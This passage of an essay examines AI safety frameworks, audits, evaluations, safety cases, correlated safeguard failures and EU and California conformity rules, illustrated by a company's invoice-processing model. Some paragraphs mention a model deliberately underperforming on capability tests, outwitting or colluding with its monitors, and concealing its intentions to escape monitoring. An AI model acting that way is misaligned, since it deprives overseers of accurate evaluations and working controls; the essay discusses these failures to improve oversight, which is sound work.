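Many frameworks require a process but not a check of its results. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised an outside review roughly every year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", as Stelling and colleagues note. A reviewer could therefore confirm that the company had tested its filters and reported to the board without assessing whether the filters worked. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, so their frameworks didn't commit them even to checking procedure internally.

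An auditor at the purchasing company might ask whether somebody reviews access rights every quarter, and be satisfied when the company produces four sets of signed minutes. But a clerk who left in spring could still be able to log in, because the reviewer signs the list without comparing it with the staff register. To check whether the reviews actually remove old access, the auditor would have to try the former clerk's login.

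Auditing processes is still useful because a serious failure may take years to appear, while an auditor can check a procedure in a week. Organisations also need procedures to find their own mistakes. The purchasing team only discovered that its software was copying old invoices into new inputs because somebody searched for the planted phrase every week. Besides requiring a procedure, a framework can require evidence of its results, such as the date of the last search and what it found.

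### Tests that differ from use

Evaluations raise a similar problem, because a model may behave differently once people start using it. Kasirzadeh points out that it can then receive inputs quite unlike those in its training or tests.

OpenAI described such a case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, staff saw kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. The model's persistence was useful for difficult problems but gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted. Short tests don't show how a model behaves after many hours of obstacles.

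Some failures are also too rare for tests to catch but common enough in use to matter, as AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer says in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* The purchasing team's 300 clean scans, for instance, were still consistent with an error rate of nearly 1%.

Collman and colleagues add that a capability test shows only the minimum a model can do, because people may get more out of it later with better tools and a capable model may deliberately underperform. They criticise developers for wording that hides this uncertainty. Where Anthropic wrote that a safety standard was appropriate for its current models, they insert the words "we believe". A reader who sees "the model does not pose this risk" should take it to mean that the tests didn't find the risk.

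Developers can improve tests by learning from how models behave in use. OpenAI turned observed failures into new evaluations, and argues that tests should match the mix and length of real tasks. It reports that when models did better on the new tests, they also behaved more safely in use. This is the right kind of evidence that a test measures something real, although it comes from the company and concerns failures that had already happened. The purchasing team can do something similar at little cost by running each new version on real invoices alongside the clerks for a month, without letting it make payments.

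### Who sets the limits

The organisation that pays for the safeguards often decides how much risk is acceptable. All twelve companies in the grading study scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms outsiders could verify.

Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, contrast this with the history of nuclear power. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry. Their main example is Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped to found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should measure the risk and leave society to decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. The public could dispute that number more easily than a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

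Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", their term for using safety engineering terms, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" (having testers attack a system), with much weaker meanings. An unverifiable claim can then sound like compliance with an established standard. Their paper mainly concerns military AI, but the criticism applies to any developer that uses these terms without stating a limit on harm. However, when a developer borrows a term, engineers also have grounds to hold the developer to its original meaning.

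Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain why better auditing alone won't solve this. They sort the field's unsolved problems into three types:

- scientists don't yet agree on the answer;
- AI practice conflicts with established risk management;
- experts agree on what to do, but organisations haven't done it properly.

An auditor can help with the last type but can't settle a scientific dispute. Ziosi and colleagues also observe that the main AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, were written largely for narrower systems than today's general-purpose models.

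AI developers set limits in a way that conflicts with established practice. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur at most once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which use what a model can do as a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. These thresholds often leave out the threat landscape. If more criminals start using a model, the risk rises even though its capabilities haven't changed.

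If developers compare their models with competitors' models, moving baselines can hide a gradual rise in risk across the industry, just as they can within one company. Google DeepMind introduced such comparisons in version 3.0 of its framework. If each new model is allowed 10% more risk than the one before, the risk could be about 2.6 times as high after ten releases. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such baselines can create a false sense of safety. Their agreement with Stelling and colleagues is only partly independent, because Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI contributed to both papers.

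In the companies' defence, they know the most about their models, and governments have not given them numerical limits to follow. Some are asking for outside rules. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements in the US. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

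A standards body could stop companies from undercutting each other's safeguards, but it would still leave the decision to the industry. Legislation could give the public a say, provided it limits the risk itself rather than just requiring each company to write a framework. Until then, companies should at least publish their own estimates and limits, as Collman and colleagues suggest. People will dispute the numbers, but they need to see them to do so.

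### Safeguards that fail together

Most designs rely on several layers of safeguards so that one catches what another misses. The benefit is much smaller if the same cause can defeat all of them.

Suppose a company puts every invoice it receives through three checks, each of which misses 10% of false invoices. Software compares the invoice with the order, a clerk approves it, and an accountant reviews it. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss 0.1% of false invoices (10% × 10% × 10%), so the company pays one in 1,000.

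But all three checks compare the invoice with the same order. Suppose that for 2% of false invoices, a dishonest employee has also entered a false order. All three checks then approve the payment. Of 1,000 false invoices, these 20 get through, along with about one of the other 980. The failure rate is about 2.1%, 21 times the first estimate.

A fourth check against the same order would only reduce the rate to 2.01%. It would be much better for the accountant to telephone the department that supposedly ordered the goods. If the call exposes 90% of false orders, only two of those 20 invoices get through, and the rate falls to about 0.3%. Checking different evidence matters more than adding another layer.

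Reliability engineers call it common-cause failure when several safeguards fail for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) looks for this in AI by comparing seven techniques for preventing harmful behaviour with seven ways they can fail. If all the techniques failed under exactly the same conditions, using several would give no more protection than using one.

Collman and colleagues argue that a powerful model may outwit a weaker model that monitors it, or collude with a monitor that is a copy of itself. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes four layers of protection and says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Its monitors work better when a model writes down its intentions as it reasons. A model that learned to conceal its intentions might both pass the tests of its behaviour and escape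 the monitors. OpenAI evaluates how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour, which is a sensible way to measure this possible shared cause of failure.

Automation can also give many errors a shared cause. Ten clerks tend to misread different invoices, but a model that can't handle a new layout may misread every invoice with that layout in one morning.

Layers are still useful, since a failure rate of 2.1% is far better than 10%. But a designer should list what the layers have in common, such as a database, a supplier, an administrator or a training set, then corrupt each shared part in a test and count how many checks still work.

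### Evidence that basic controls help

The best-known evidence in favour of conformity comes from ordinary cyber security. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations with five basic controls, including keeping software up to date and restricting access to accounts. According to the National Cyber Security Centre, certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than uncertified ones. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification.

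Organisations choose whether to certify, so the 92% difference in claims between certified and uncertified organisations does not prove that the scheme works, although the UK government has said that it does. Suppose 10% of uncertified organisations make a claim each year and 0.8% of certified ones do, which gives the 92% difference. The certified organisations might already have been more careful, so that only 4% of them would have claimed without the scheme. Certification would then have reduced their claims by 80%. If only 0.8% would have claimed without it, certification would have had no effect on their claims, and the published percentage would still be 92%.

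The figure has also changed. According to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024), the official evaluation cited an earlier estimate of 80% fewer claims. At that rate, certified organisations would make 20 claims for every 100 made by a similar number of uncertified ones, instead of 8. CyberSmart, a security vendor, also reports that 80% of the organisations surveyed agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, but this is the opinion of people who had already decided to certify.

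The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million organisations, or fewer than 1%, were certified in early 2024. Criminals who encounter a certified company can therefore easily find a less secure one. If every organisation were certified, some of those criminals would improve their methods, and each company might benefit less.

Some of the effect is probably still real, because many attacks exploit old software and careless access, which these controls address directly. A fairer test would compare claims before and after certification at companies that certified only because a customer demanded it.

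The evidence supports adopting basic controls against common attacks. It doesn't transfer easily to frameworks that mainly require a management process, or to rare catastrophes, which wouldn't appear in a few years of insurance claims.

Written frameworks also give outsiders a shared vocabulary and a record to check. xAI published one version of its framework in February 2025 and another in August. Stelling and colleagues compared the two and showed that xAI had dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and had changed "would" to "may" in several places. Nobody outside the company could have noticed these changes without the first version.

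### What a safety case adds

*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that safety cases, the structured arguments on which Ortega would base incident reporting, are already common in aviation and nuclear power. A checklist requires a company to show that it ran a test, while a safety case also requires it to explain why the result supports the conclusion. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues recommend that developers use safety cases to carry out the plans in their frameworks.

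For an advanced model, the argument is usually that it lacks a dangerous ability, that controls would prevent the harm, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. The purchasing company would use the second kind. It claims that no text in an email can send money to a fraudster, and supports this in three steps:

1. The payment service takes the account number from the supplier register, whatever the model returns. The scripted test is the evidence.
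2. No other program can instruct the bank. The bank's list of authorised connections is the evidence.
3. The register contains the right accounts. The evidence is that two people approve every change.

A reviewer then discovers that the two approvers know each other's passwords. Either of them could change the register alone, so the third step and the claim both fail, although no test result has changed. A reviewer working from a checklist with a tick beside "two people approve changes" might never have discovered this.

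OpenAI proposed something similar on 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI aspired to documentation that would amount to a safety case, but acknowledged that it would be difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

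Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training. The safety case covers the model's training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the training run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument, and a discovery that might invalidate it triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

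The dissenting report only partly addresses the common objection that asking people to build an argument for safety encourages them to believe it. The dissenter and the senior reviewers all work for a company that loses money when training stops, so their checks share a weakness, like the three invoice checks. The rule on pausing is more valuable because it commits the company before anybody knows how inconvenient a discovery will be. Mowshowitz isn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thinks it would be far ahead of present practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

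A safety case still depends on its assumptions. If an argument needs five independent assumptions, and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%. One false assumption may not lead to harm, but it removes the justification for saying that harm is unlikely. Before July 2026, OpenAI could have written a safety case based on a sandbox that had passed its tests, but it would have been useful mainly if it had led someone to ask what else the agents could reach.

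Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also stress that a safety case applies to a given context. The purchasing company's safety case covers invoices, so the company needs a new case if it starts to use the same model for payroll.

### Legal conformity

Conformity can have legal consequences that have little to do with evidence. Under the EU AI Act, if a high-risk system meets a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees with this presumption of conformity has to show what is wrong. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose models creates the presumption by itself.

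The presumption of conformity determines who has to prove what in a dispute. It gives companies a useful, predictable way to meet the law, but it adds no information about how a system behaves. It doesn't cover legal requirements that the standard leaves out.

The law may cover less than the developer's own risk management. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the compliance document it added in May, applies to released models and only in some cases to internal ones. OpenAI keeps its broader Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Even that framework was out of date by August 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company said that month it was rewriting its safety rules. A developer can therefore conform fully to rules that it wants to replace.

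In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise less, because wording such as "we may consider" is hard to violate.

### Questions for a claim of conformity

A reviewer who is told that a system conforms to a framework can ask the questions below. The answers are invented and are about the purchasing company.

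| Question | An answer that should worry the reviewer | A better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the framework did you follow, and for which system and use? | "We follow NIST" | "Version 1.0, for the invoice system we released in May. It doesn't cover the tool that answers clerks' questions" |
| Which threats did you leave out, and what limits the damage from those you missed? | "We covered the whole list" | "Here are the exclusions, with reasons and dates. The payment service stops at €100,000 a day" |
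| What did the auditor test, and what did they only read about? | "We passed" | "She tried to pay an unregistered account and failed. She only read the minutes of our reviews" |
| How do the tests differ from real use? | "The model made no errors" | "The 300 scans came from last month's post, but none were handwritten" |
| Who set the limit on risk, and who suffers if it is too high? | "The risk is acceptable" | "The finance director set €50,000 a year. Suppliers had no say, so we don't count leaks of their prices as acceptable" |
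| Which single failure would defeat several safeguards? | "We have three layers" | "A false order would, so the accountant telephones the department that placed it" |
| Which assumption would overturn your conclusion if it were false, and who has tried to disprove it? | "We are confident in the design" | "We assume that no other program can instruct the bank. A tester from outside the team tried to find one in October" |
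| What has gone wrong since the assessment, and what did you change? | "Nothing has gone wrong" | "Old invoices got into the model's input. The release system now blocks such changes until the security engineer approves them" |
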